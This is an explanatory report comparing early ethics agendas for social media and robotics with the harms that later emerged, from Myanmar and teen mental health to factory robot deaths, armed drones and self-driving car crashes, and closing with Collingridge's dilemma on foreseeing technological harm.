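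The extent to which Facebook caused the violence is far less certain. The army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, and the mission itself called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. In 2018, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence. Amnesty International (2022), in *The Social Atrocity*, argued that Facebook's ranking system had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya.

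Facebook had been repeatedly warned about Myanmar. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at the company's headquarters that the site could play the part there that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters found that early that year only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. These warnings came long after the 2008 agreement, and American child-safety officials had no reason to be thinking about Myanmar. The Global Network Initiative, a set of human rights commitments that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped to launch in October 2008, was better placed to anticipate this harm, but it dealt with governments that censored users or demanded their data, not with governments that spread hatred through their own accounts.

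The shortage of staff abroad continued. According to a 2020 document reported by the *New York Times*, Facebook devoted 87% of the time it budgeted for classifying misinformation to the United States, although North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users. The company replied that the figure excluded third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries.

Coordinated political manipulation was also missing from the agenda in 2008. Facebook later estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posed as American activists before and after the 2016 election. To test whether such posts persuaded people, Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of about 1,500 Americans with data on what they could have seen on Twitter. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to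 Russian accounts, and detected no effect on attitudes or voting. The number of people reached greatly overstates the harm, although one study of one platform cannot rule out an effect on a close election.

### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 issues surveyed, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with an issue thought Instagram had helped than thought it had made things worse. Both claims relied on teenagers' own guesses about what caused their feelings.

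Independent researchers disagree about how large the association between social media use and well-being is and whether it is causal. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2022) objected that this lumped social media together with television and girls together with boys. For girls' social media use alone, they found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which would explain 1% to 4% of the variation. They consider this substantial for a single habit. Neither analysis can show whether heavy use makes girls unhappy or whether unhappiness leads to heavier use.

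Experiments deal with that problem better. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 American election. Most stopped for only a week and served as a comparison group. Compared with them, people who stayed off for six weeks reported emotional well-being that was 0.06 standard deviations higher for Facebook and 0.04 higher for Instagram. The larger effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had included very short experiments, in which withdrawal might hide any benefit. Experiments on individuals also cannot show what would happen if all of a teenager's friends stopped at once.

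Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used this to compare students' answers to a regular health survey before and after it arrived. Poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The students were mostly over 18, and Facebook then had no ranked feed, "like" button or endless scrolling. If the result is right, some harm came from students comparing themselves with others, and changing the feed would not remove it. The survey answers needed to detect this harm already existed in 2008, but nobody had thought to analyse them this way.

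In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population. A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority, which is what most of the lawsuits allege.

### Verdicts, settlements and age limits

Juries reached the first big verdicts in March 2026. One in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge upheld the jury's $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

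The states then settled with Meta in August. They had started investigating after the newspaper reports of 2021 (Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). A federal judge approved the deal within hours (Michigan Public, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and schools can still sue it (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). South Carolina, which had left the working group over predators in 2009, joined the settlement. Blumenthal's emphasis also changed. As a senator, he chaired the October 2021 hearing at which Haugen testified, and he later co-wrote a bill to protect children from addictive design and other harms.

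The documents gave compulsive use the kinds of features that had made online predators an attractive issue for officials in 2008: teenage girls as victims, a company that seemed to have known, and time limits as a remedy. American law also encouraged this focus, because Section 230 protects websites from most claims over what users post, which gives lawyers good reason to sue over a site's design. Rohingya refugees who sued Facebook in California in 2021 have won no compensation. The size of the settlements therefore partly reflects which harms American officials and lawyers could act on.

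Money is an unstable measure of harm. In September a second New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of app developers (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). In October a judge ordered the company to pay the state $25 billion (Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Measured by money, privacy overtook compulsive use within two months. The order comes to nearly $12,000 for each New Mexican, compared with about $50 per American for the states' settlement, but it is implausible that New Mexicans suffered more than 200 times as much.

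Age checks, which the attorneys general had wanted as protection against predators, have become the main tool against social media's other harms. Since December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January, though that figure does not show how many children got back on. Denmark, France and Malaysia have announced plans for age limits. About half of American states require age checks for adult content or social media, according to Trusted Future (2026).

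Checking ages online is still technically difficult, as it was in 2008. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) notes that an age limit below 18, such as 16, is harder to apply because many minors close to the limit have no government identity document. It is also hard to prove that an adult who gives consent is the child's parent. The new limits have one advantage over the old proposal, because a rule against compulsive use can do some good even if a determined minority evades it, while a check meant to stop predators fails if predators get around it.

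### Did the task force play down predators too much?

The figures available in 2008 supported the task force. Its report put the share of young internet users who had received unwanted sexual solicitations well below the 19% found in 2000, according to Rizo's *AGs study online threats to children decreasing*. The same series of University of New Hampshire surveys found 13% in 2005 and 9% in 2010.

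Reports of grooming have since risen steeply. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a member of the task force, received about 44,000 reports of online enticement in 2021, 546,000 in 2024, and almost 519,000 in the first half of 2025. These totals exaggerate the growth in crime, because a law passed in 2024 required companies to report enticement, and several reports can concern the same offender or child. They also omit children who told nobody and whose messages no company noticed.

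The clearest new danger is sexual extortion for money. Typically, a criminal posing as a girl persuades a teenage boy to send a nude picture, then threatens to send it to his friends and family unless he pays. The National Center knows of at least 36 teenage boys who have killed themselves since 2021 after such threats. One was Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan, who died in March 2022 within hours of the first message. Two Nigerian brothers who had contacted him through a hacked Instagram account each received 17 and a half years in prison.

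DeMay's case did not match either side's view of the danger in 2008. The men who targeted him wanted money and never needed to meet him, so a search for registered American sex offenders would not have found them, and an age check on new accounts would not have stopped someone using a stolen account. But the task force advised concentrating on children with troubled lives, which would probably have missed a popular boy like him.

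A survey by David Finkelhor, Heather Turner and Deirdre Colburn (2022) asked 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28 about their childhoods. About 5% reported online grooming by an adult, and 3.5% reported sexual extortion. Across all the online sexual offences covered, most offenders were partners, friends or acquaintances. The task force was therefore right about who usually commits these offences, though the survey was too early to capture much of the recent wave of extortion by strangers.

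The attorneys general were wrong about the evidence in 2009, but their concern looks more justified now. In the suit that led to the $375 million verdict against Meta, New Mexico alleged that the company's platforms were a "breeding ground" for predators, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

The table grades the agenda of 2008, taking the agreement, the project plan and the task force's own summary together.

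| Concern | Attention in 2008 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming by adults | Prioritised | About 5% of young American adults report it from childhood, reports rising steeply since 2021 |
| Bullying by peers | Listed in the agreement, ranked as most frequent by the task force | About 16% of US high school students a year |
| Theft of data collected for age checks | Listed | Identity photos of about 70,000 Discord users exposed |
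| Sexual extortion for money | Absent | At least 36 suicides of teenage boys since 2021 |
| Compulsive use and feeds ranked to hold attention | Absent | Settlement of up to $17 billion, small and disputed average effects on mental health |
| Companies' own use of personal data | Absent | Order to pay New Mexico $25 billion, partly over privacy |
| Incitement in countries where companies had few staff | Absent | UN criticism over Myanmar, share of the violence due to Facebook unknown |
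| Coordinated political manipulation | Absent | Up to 126 million people reached by one Russian campaign, no effect on votes found in a Twitter study |

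## Robotics and harms sorted by type of robot

The attorneys general who negotiated with MySpace were dealing with a service that millions of children already used. Roboticists had more choice when they wrote their own ethics agenda in 2006. They could focus on the robots already at work, mostly in factories, or on the walking, talking robots their laboratories hoped to build. They covered both but gave far more attention to the second kind.

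*EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) is the fullest statement of this agenda. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) agreed to fund the project in 2005, and the participants met in Genoa for almost a week in February and March 2006.

### Who wrote the Roadmap

The organisers chose participants for their previous work on the ethics of technology or robots, their "cross-cultural attitude" and their interest in applied ethics. These criteria favoured people who had already joined the discussion, although the first international symposium on roboethics had taken place only two years earlier. More than 50 people from the sciences and humanities contributed. The Roadmap names 13 disciplines the new field would need, including theology and industrial design, and eight kinds of institution that should help, including parliaments and the mass media. Neither list includes trade unions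 or specialists in workplace safety.

The participants considered only developments they could reasonably foresee within ten years. They also chose to examine the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and to leave out any ethics that engineers might build into the machines.

The participants considered it premature to debate whether robots could be conscious or deserve rights, although people often assume that early robot ethics was mainly about these questions. They only hinted at consciousness, free will and emotions in robots, and did not examine whether people would owe robots the respect they owe human workers. In the terms used for the other agendas, they excluded these questions. That was a sound decision for a ten-year plan, since no robot of 2016 had a serious claim to be conscious.

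The common belief has some basis. The Roadmap opens by forecasting that humanity will live alongside "the first alien intelligence" it has ever met. *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) summarised the project for a journal issue on ethics and robotics, alongside articles on whether a robot can be a moral agent, on Japanese comics and on Sony's robot dog, Aibo. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011) reprints the issue's 13 abstracts, none of which is about factory robots. But one contributor, Peter Asaro, argued that the practical aim of robot ethics should be to prevent robots from doing harm.

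### Eight types of robot

EURON already had a research plan covering the next 20 years. The participants adopted the plan's list of robot types with few changes and asked what ethical problems each type might cause.

| Type of robot | Problems in the Roadmap |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behaviour, dangerous mistakes, takeover by criminals, unemployment, emotional attachment, use as a tool to control people |
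| Industrial robots | Loss of workplaces, technical dependability |
| Home robots and intelligent houses | Addiction, safety, security, privacy, unclear liability, psychological problems |
| Networked robots | Hacking, privacy, unclear liability, reliance on complex systems |
| Outdoor robots, including vehicles | Over-exploitation of the planet, threats to other species, addiction, conversion to military or terrorist use |
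| Medical robots | Expense, potentially fatal breakdowns, less dexterity and sensation for the surgeon |
| Military robots | Unpredictable behaviour, unclear liability, inability to cope with a complex battlefield, strain on soldiers |
| Educational robots and toys | Confusion between real and artificial, addiction, attachment, misinformation |

The section on humanoids runs to about three pages and lists nine problems, with detailed recommendations. These include giving humanoids serial numbers, like cars, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. The participants called industrial robots the main field of robot research and manufacturing, but the section on them takes up less than a page and lists two problems, one of which is "loss of workplaces", meaning lost jobs.

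The participants thought humanoids combined almost all the features of other robots, so the long section on them partly served as a general one. Veruggio's *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* used humanoids as the sample chapter for a conference that year, but the conference was about humanoids. Even so, the participants wanted to analyse "the current situation rather than the imaginable", and in 2006 humanoids were mostly research projects.

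### Deaths in factories

The participants also wrote that robotics, unlike other sciences, "has not yet been affected by practical ethical cases", although workers had by then been dying in accidents with robots for 27 years.

The first person known to have been killed by a robot was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old who worked for Ford in Michigan. On January 25, 1979, he went to fetch a part from a storage bin because the one-ton robot that normally did this was too slow. Its arm struck him in the head. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. His family argued that it had no safety mechanism, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

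In July 1984 a robot killed an experienced operator at an American die-casting company. He had apparently entered the robot's work area to clear scrap metal while it was running, and it pinned him against a steel pole. The company had installed the pole to stop the arm if it moved erratically. That December the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government research agency, issued a public alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984).

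Two years later, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, compared the case with four deaths in Japan. All five victims were experienced workers who had bypassed a safety measure and entered the robot's range to fix something. The robot struck them from behind and crushed them against other equipment. The researchers suggested that future deaths would follow the same pattern, and most seem to have done so. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read each description to confirm that a robot was involved, and found 41 deaths. In 32 of them a robot moving under its own power hit the victim, and at least 24 happened during maintenance.

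Nineteen of those deaths occurred before 2005. In 1987 a Japanese official said industrial robots had killed ten people in nine years, according to the Associated Press' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*. Together with the American deaths of 1979 and 1984, these make at least 31 deaths before the meeting in Genoa, and the count omits most countries and many years.

"Technical dependability" might refer to this danger, since some engineers count safety as part of dependability. But the robot that killed the operator in 1984 was dependable in the sense that it carried out its program. It kept pressing on his chest because nobody had programmed it to stop.

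One likely reason for the omission is that factory safety already had its own inspectors, standards and researchers, and the participants may have left the subject to them. Even the specialists did not know the whole history. Sanderson and his colleagues described the 1984 death as the first publicly documented case in the United States, although Williams had died five years earlier.

The omission probably led to few deaths. Robot-related American deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while factories worldwide installed more and more robots. NIOSH had earlier announced a higher count, 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, and Layne's stricter check of each case may explain the difference. On either count, robots account for a tiny share of the well over 100,000 American deaths from work injuries in those years.

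Injuries are more common than deaths, but the counts depend heavily on the reporting rules. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in American reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly cut off fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

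Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work, one of the benefits in the Roadmap. Rania Gihleb and colleagues (2022) compared American regions with different exposure to industrial robots. Regions where exposure was one standard deviation higher had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. These regions also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol, possibly because people had lost jobs to robots.

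Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) later did list physical safety in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, calling it an "obvious issue", although their main example was a pizza delivery robot on a pavement. They acknowledged that their research interests might have skewed their choices.

### Injuries in warehouses

Amazon now has more than a million robots, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Most of them carry shelves of goods to workers, who used to walk to the shelves. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied how this affected injuries at more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020 (SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, according to George Mason University's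 *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025).

The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People who worked with robots found the job less exhausting but more repetitive, and some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere. The increase in non-severe injuries was largest at busy times such as the winter holidays.

Other figures seem to contradict the study. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, at least 54% more than at its other sites (OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*). By contrast, Amazon's figures for 2022 show 15% fewer recorded injuries at robotic sites and 18% fewer injuries that caused someone to miss work (GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient*).

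Much of the disagreement is about what counts as serious. Burtch and his colleagues called an injury severe if the worker missed work, and non-severe if it led only to something like lighter duties. The unions counted both as serious. A strained shoulder that puts someone on light duty for a month therefore counts against robots in the unions' figures but not in the study's count of severe injuries. Amazon's lower total for 2022 is harder to reconcile with the study, though it covers a later year and simply compares sites that may differ in other ways.

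The Roadmap did not list faster or more repetitive work among the problems of industrial robots. The participants expected robots to take over "de-humanising jobs" and had not considered that a robot might do the walking and leave the repetitive work to a person.

### Jobs and wages

The participants did list job losses for both industrial robots and humanoids, and recommended retraining and welfare policies. Economists have since tested in detail whether robots cause job losses.

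Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. They did this because a struggling factory might buy robots to survive, so a direct comparison of robot numbers and job losses could mislead. They estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of adults with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, which implies a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs.

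In Germany, which had many more robots per worker, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found no overall job loss between 1994 and 2014, because new service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing. Companies mostly kept their existing staff, often in different roles, and hired fewer young people. Job losses were therefore a reasonable concern, but their size depends on the country as well as on the robots. This supports the Roadmap's emphasis on welfare and retraining.

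### Surgery and the home

The warning that a surgical robot might break down with fatal results was accurate. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) examined 10,624 reports about robotic surgery that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into some patients, and electrical sparks burned others. Surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations in the United States from 2007 to 2013 alone, so reported deaths were rare. However, the reports are a poor measure of the risk, because hospitals miss or fail to report some incidents, and a patient who dies during robotic surgery may have died of something else.

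The Roadmap did not cover the possibility that a robot might work perfectly and still be a bad choice. In 2018 Pedro Ramirez and colleagues published a trial of 631 women with early cervical cancer, in which surgeons removed the womb by either open or keyhole surgery. After three years, 99% of the women who had open surgery were alive, compared with 93.8% of those who had keyhole surgery. Robots assisted in only about 16% of the keyhole operations, so the trial is stronger evidence about keyhole surgery than about robots. It is still relevant to surgical robots because they are sold mainly as a way to make keyhole surgery easier.

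The section on home robots was right about privacy. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers labelling images from test versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, had posted some of them on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer said the people in the test had agreed to record data. In 2024 hackers took control of Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. The participants had listed hacking under networked robots. They also feared that people would become emotionally attached to humanoids and toys, but people have since formed such attachments mostly to chatbots.

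### Armed drones

Measured by deaths, war is the main harm from robots, and the participants took it seriously. They wrote that the use of military robots against people who lack such technology was urgent enough to need its own investigation, as was terrorism. They listed "remotely-piloted bombers" among military robots. In the section on outdoor robots, they warned that people might convert civilian machines into weapons.

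The first of these weapons was already in use. American drones had been firing missiles since 2001, and in November 2002 one killed six people in a car in Yemen. This is another reason the statement about practical ethical cases was wrong in 2006. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism later estimated that American strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, including some by piloted aircraft, had killed between 910 and 2,200 civilians.

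About a decade after the Roadmap, combatants were converting civilian machines into weapons. The Islamic State group dropped grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. Since 2022, both sides in the war in Ukraine have used cheap drones on a huge scale. In 2025, Ukrainian officials attributed around 70% of casualties to drones. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine found that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 by the end of April 2025. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province were crimes against humanity.

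The participants were less accurate about why these weapons would be dangerous. They worried about robots that learn and behave unpredictably, and about who would be liable. Some newer drones can follow a target without a pilot, but in Kherson the operators had cameras and could see the people they were attacking. Knowing who was responsible in principle did not protect the victims. The participants had also listed fewer deaths in the "Robotized Army" as a benefit, but that benefit does not extend to the people on the other side.

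### Self-driving cars

The Roadmap lists autonomous road vehicles as one of several types of outdoor robot. The problems it gives for that group are mostly environmental and do not include collisions. This omission is surprising because cars were already known to kill people, and five driverless vehicles had completed a 132-mile desert race in October 2005.

About ten years later, when companies were testing such cars on public roads, the best-known ethical research asked whom a car should spare. In 2016 Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues put a game called the Moral Machine online. In each scene a self-driving car's brakes had failed, and the player chose which of two groups it would kill. The scenes varied nine things:

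- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- men or women
- passengers or pedestrians
- people crossing legally or illegally
- high or low social status
- fit or unfit people
- staying on course or swerving

The website combined these features largely at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each mattered. By 2018 they had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players strongly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, and they spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The players were volunteers, many of them young men, so the results do not represent any country's population.

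The Moral Machine game assumed a car that could recognise people's ages and occupations and steer precisely into one group or the other. The cars on the road were far less capable. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

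Other serious crashes also had ordinary causes, and none was found to involve a car choosing between victims. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, misclassified the impact as a side collision, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. In 2024 federal regulators linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention.

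Defenders of the Moral Machine reply that Awad and his colleagues meant it to find out what the public would accept before companies and governments made rules, not to forecast. In 2017, for example, a German ethics commission had said that cars must not choose between people by age, and the game showed how unpopular that rule might be. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan, who all worked on the experiment, also argue that cars distribute risk even when nobody faces certain death. A car that keeps farther from a lorry may pass closer to a cyclist, and over millions of journeys that determines who gets hurt. This is a good argument for studying how cars distribute risk, but the game's results are of limited use for that because players chose between certain deaths rather than between small risks.

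The best recent evidence on safety comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, whose cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo compared its record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of human drivers in similar conditions. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in this result, but the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The data are much weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance. Most of the miles were also on city streets, because Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

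On November 11, 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported. Road closures are routine for human drivers, but several of the cars had driven into a section closed for roadworks, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were blocking traffic. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, and suspended driverless freeway rides across the country.

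The table grades the 2004–06 agenda by the Roadmap's scope and its lists of problems. The project had no money to distribute, so the highest possible grade is for a problem that was listed and marked as urgent.

| Concern | Attention in 2004–06 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Workers killed by industrial robots | Absent, unless "technical dependability" covers it | 41 US deaths from 1992 to 2017, fewer injuries overall where robots are common |
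| Faster and more repetitive work | Absent for industrial robots | 77% more non-severe injuries and 40% fewer severe ones at Amazon's robotic warehouses |
| Job losses | Listed | About 400,000 US jobs by one estimate, no overall loss in Germany |
| Failures of surgical robots | Listed | 144 deaths in US reports from 2000 to 2013, cause often unclear |
| Privacy and hacking in the home | Listed | Private images leaked, vacuum cleaners hijacked |
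| Armed robots | Listed as urgent | At least 395 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine by April 2025, far more soldiers |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Absent for outdoor robots | Some deaths, but 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's count |
| Robot consciousness and rights | Excluded as premature | No robot widely accepted as conscious |

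## Unforeseeable harms and ignored warnings

The roboticists who met in 2006 left out factory deaths, a danger that a US government agency had publicised in 1984. In 2008, the attorneys general said nothing about incitement in Myanmar, but almost nobody there used Facebook yet, and probably nobody knew about that danger.

The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped cause one harm of each kind. In 1921 his team at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking. Some workers who made the additive soon died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned publicly that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. Companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades. In 1928 Midgley's team developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a refrigerant that neither burned nor poisoned people. Chemists did not work out that CFCs could destroy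 the ozone layer until 1974. A committee on the ethics of petrol could have listed lead poisoning in 1925 because Henderson had warned of it, but a committee on the ethics of refrigerators in 1928 would have had no such warning about the ozone layer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why people may learn about a harm too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that while a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and by the time they are plain, "control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote this passage and complain that many scholars who cite it ignore the rest of his work.

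A technology becomes hard to control because people arrange other things around it. Once families have bought houses that they can reach only by car, a city cannot simply take the cars away.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, rather than trying harder to predict harms. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and distrusted projects such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, which took years and a great deal of money to build before anyone could learn from them. If ignorance explains most misses, this is good advice, because even a much longer list of worries might not include the main harm.

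He also saw that experts can restrict what everyone else learns. Genus and Stirling mention his concern about fields that a few experts dominate, as Robert Kehoe dominated the study of lead in the 1930s. His findings determined a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Kehoe was medical adviser to the company that sold Midgley's petrol additive.

### Why a prototype reveals so little

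Some harms appear only when many people use a technology. Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, summarises the philosopher James Moor's argument that ethical problems multiply as a technology spreads, because more users do more kinds of things with it. The number of users can matter even when they all use the technology in the same way. For example, glyphosate-resistant weeds are unlikely to appear when one farmer sprays a single test plot, but become more likely when many farmers spray their fields.

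Other harms depend on how a company decides to make money. Someone who inspected every machine on the internet in 1989 would have found no advertising trackers, because the rules on much of the network restricted commercial use. The people who later built businesses on tracking had not yet decided to build them.

A harm may also depend on a second invention. *Going Beyond Initial A Priori Analysis* (2014), a chapter of the National Academies' study on spotting ethical problems in advance, gives the example of lasers. Engineers saw early on that lasers could carry messages through the air, but sending laser light through cables depended on cheap optical fibre, which hardly anyone had anticipated. Similarly, police could not trace a suspect through distant cousins until DNA tests were cheap enough for large numbers of people to buy them for fun.

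The National Academies add that the uncertainties compound. A forecast might depend on five guesses, about the science, the cost, the competition, the public's reaction and the eventual use. If each guess independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33% (0.8⁵).

### Old dangers in new technologies

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that Collingridge's dilemma overstates how little people know about a technology's harms early on. A new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. An engine of a new design still burns fuel, and chemists can predict much of what comes out of the exhaust, because even a disruptive invention does not "disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Most of the big successes in controlling pollution involved familiar kinds of harm. The long fights came when scientists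 discovered a new way for something to cause harm, as with CFCs and the ozone layer, or pesticides that build up in animals' fat. The article therefore treats a newly discovered mechanism of harm as a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

It also puts harms that depend on people's behaviour among the difficult ones, and gives the effect of smartphones and social media on teenagers as an example.

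A factory inspector in 1900 would have understood why a one-ton robot arm is dangerous. Herbicide-resistant weeds were also already known, since botanists had reported weeds resistant to another herbicide by 1970. Compulsive use of social media was harder to foresee, because it depends on what millions of teenagers do with a product and with one another.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010) raise a more philosophical objection in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. They question three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. They note, for instance, that Collingridge was vague about what counts as early or late and imagined politicians controlling a technology from outside. They argue that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so critics can examine that purpose before the consequences can be measured. Recombinant DNA only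 partly supports this argument, because most critics did not know about Stanford's patent application.

Collingridge's argument survives these objections in a weaker form. He wrote about knowing enough to *justify* control, which is harder than naming a possible harm. In 1972 Richard Roblin, who later helped organise Asilomar, could say that gene therapy might have unknown side effects, but not how many patients would die. That kind of ignorance is a fair excuse for not restricting a technology. But adding a concern to an ethics agenda, or paying one person to look into it, requires far less evidence than a ban, so the same ignorance is a poor excuse for leaving the concern out.

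### Looking for a contemporary warning

Collingridge's dilemma cannot show whether a particular group was ignorant of a harm. Looking for warnings made at the time is a more direct test. Selection is a better explanation than ignorance if the group left out a harm that someone had warned about, and a worse one if there was no warning.

The test has a serious weakness because some of the thousands of warnings will fit any outcome. Elon University's database of early internet predictions contains statements by 1,000 people. If each person had only a 1 in 200 chance of describing a particular later harm by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or more than 99%. A historian who already knows the outcome will find a match and pass over the rest. Failing to find a warning also proves little, since one may exist in a trade journal that nobody has digitised.

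The test is fairer if it also requires that the warning explained how the harm would come about and that the group had good reason to know of the warning. The table lists one missed or neglected harm for each of the five older agendas.

| Agenda | Harm | Dated warning | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1973–76 | Injuries and deaths from gene therapy | 1972, article in *Science* by Roblin and a co-author | Selection |
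| Internet, 1986–96 | Control by a few companies | February 1995, article on Microsoft in *Upside* magazine | Ignorance, for the professional lists of 1986–91 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–91 | Commercial control of genetic data, listed but not prioritised | 1988, two official studies that named commercialisation as a chief concern | Selection |
| Robotics, 2004–06 | Deaths of factory workers | December 1984, US government safety alert | Selection |
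| Social media, 2008 | Compulsive use | March 2008, editorial by the psychiatrist Jerald Block | Unclear |

Every row contains a warning, as expected from the arithmetic, so the cases have to be distinguished mainly by the two conditions. Recombinant DNA meets them most clearly, because Roblin helped to organise the conference that excluded the subject he had written about. The 1988 studies were about the genome project itself. The robot alert described how a man had died and how to prevent similar deaths, and anyone reviewing the dangers of industrial robots should have come across it.

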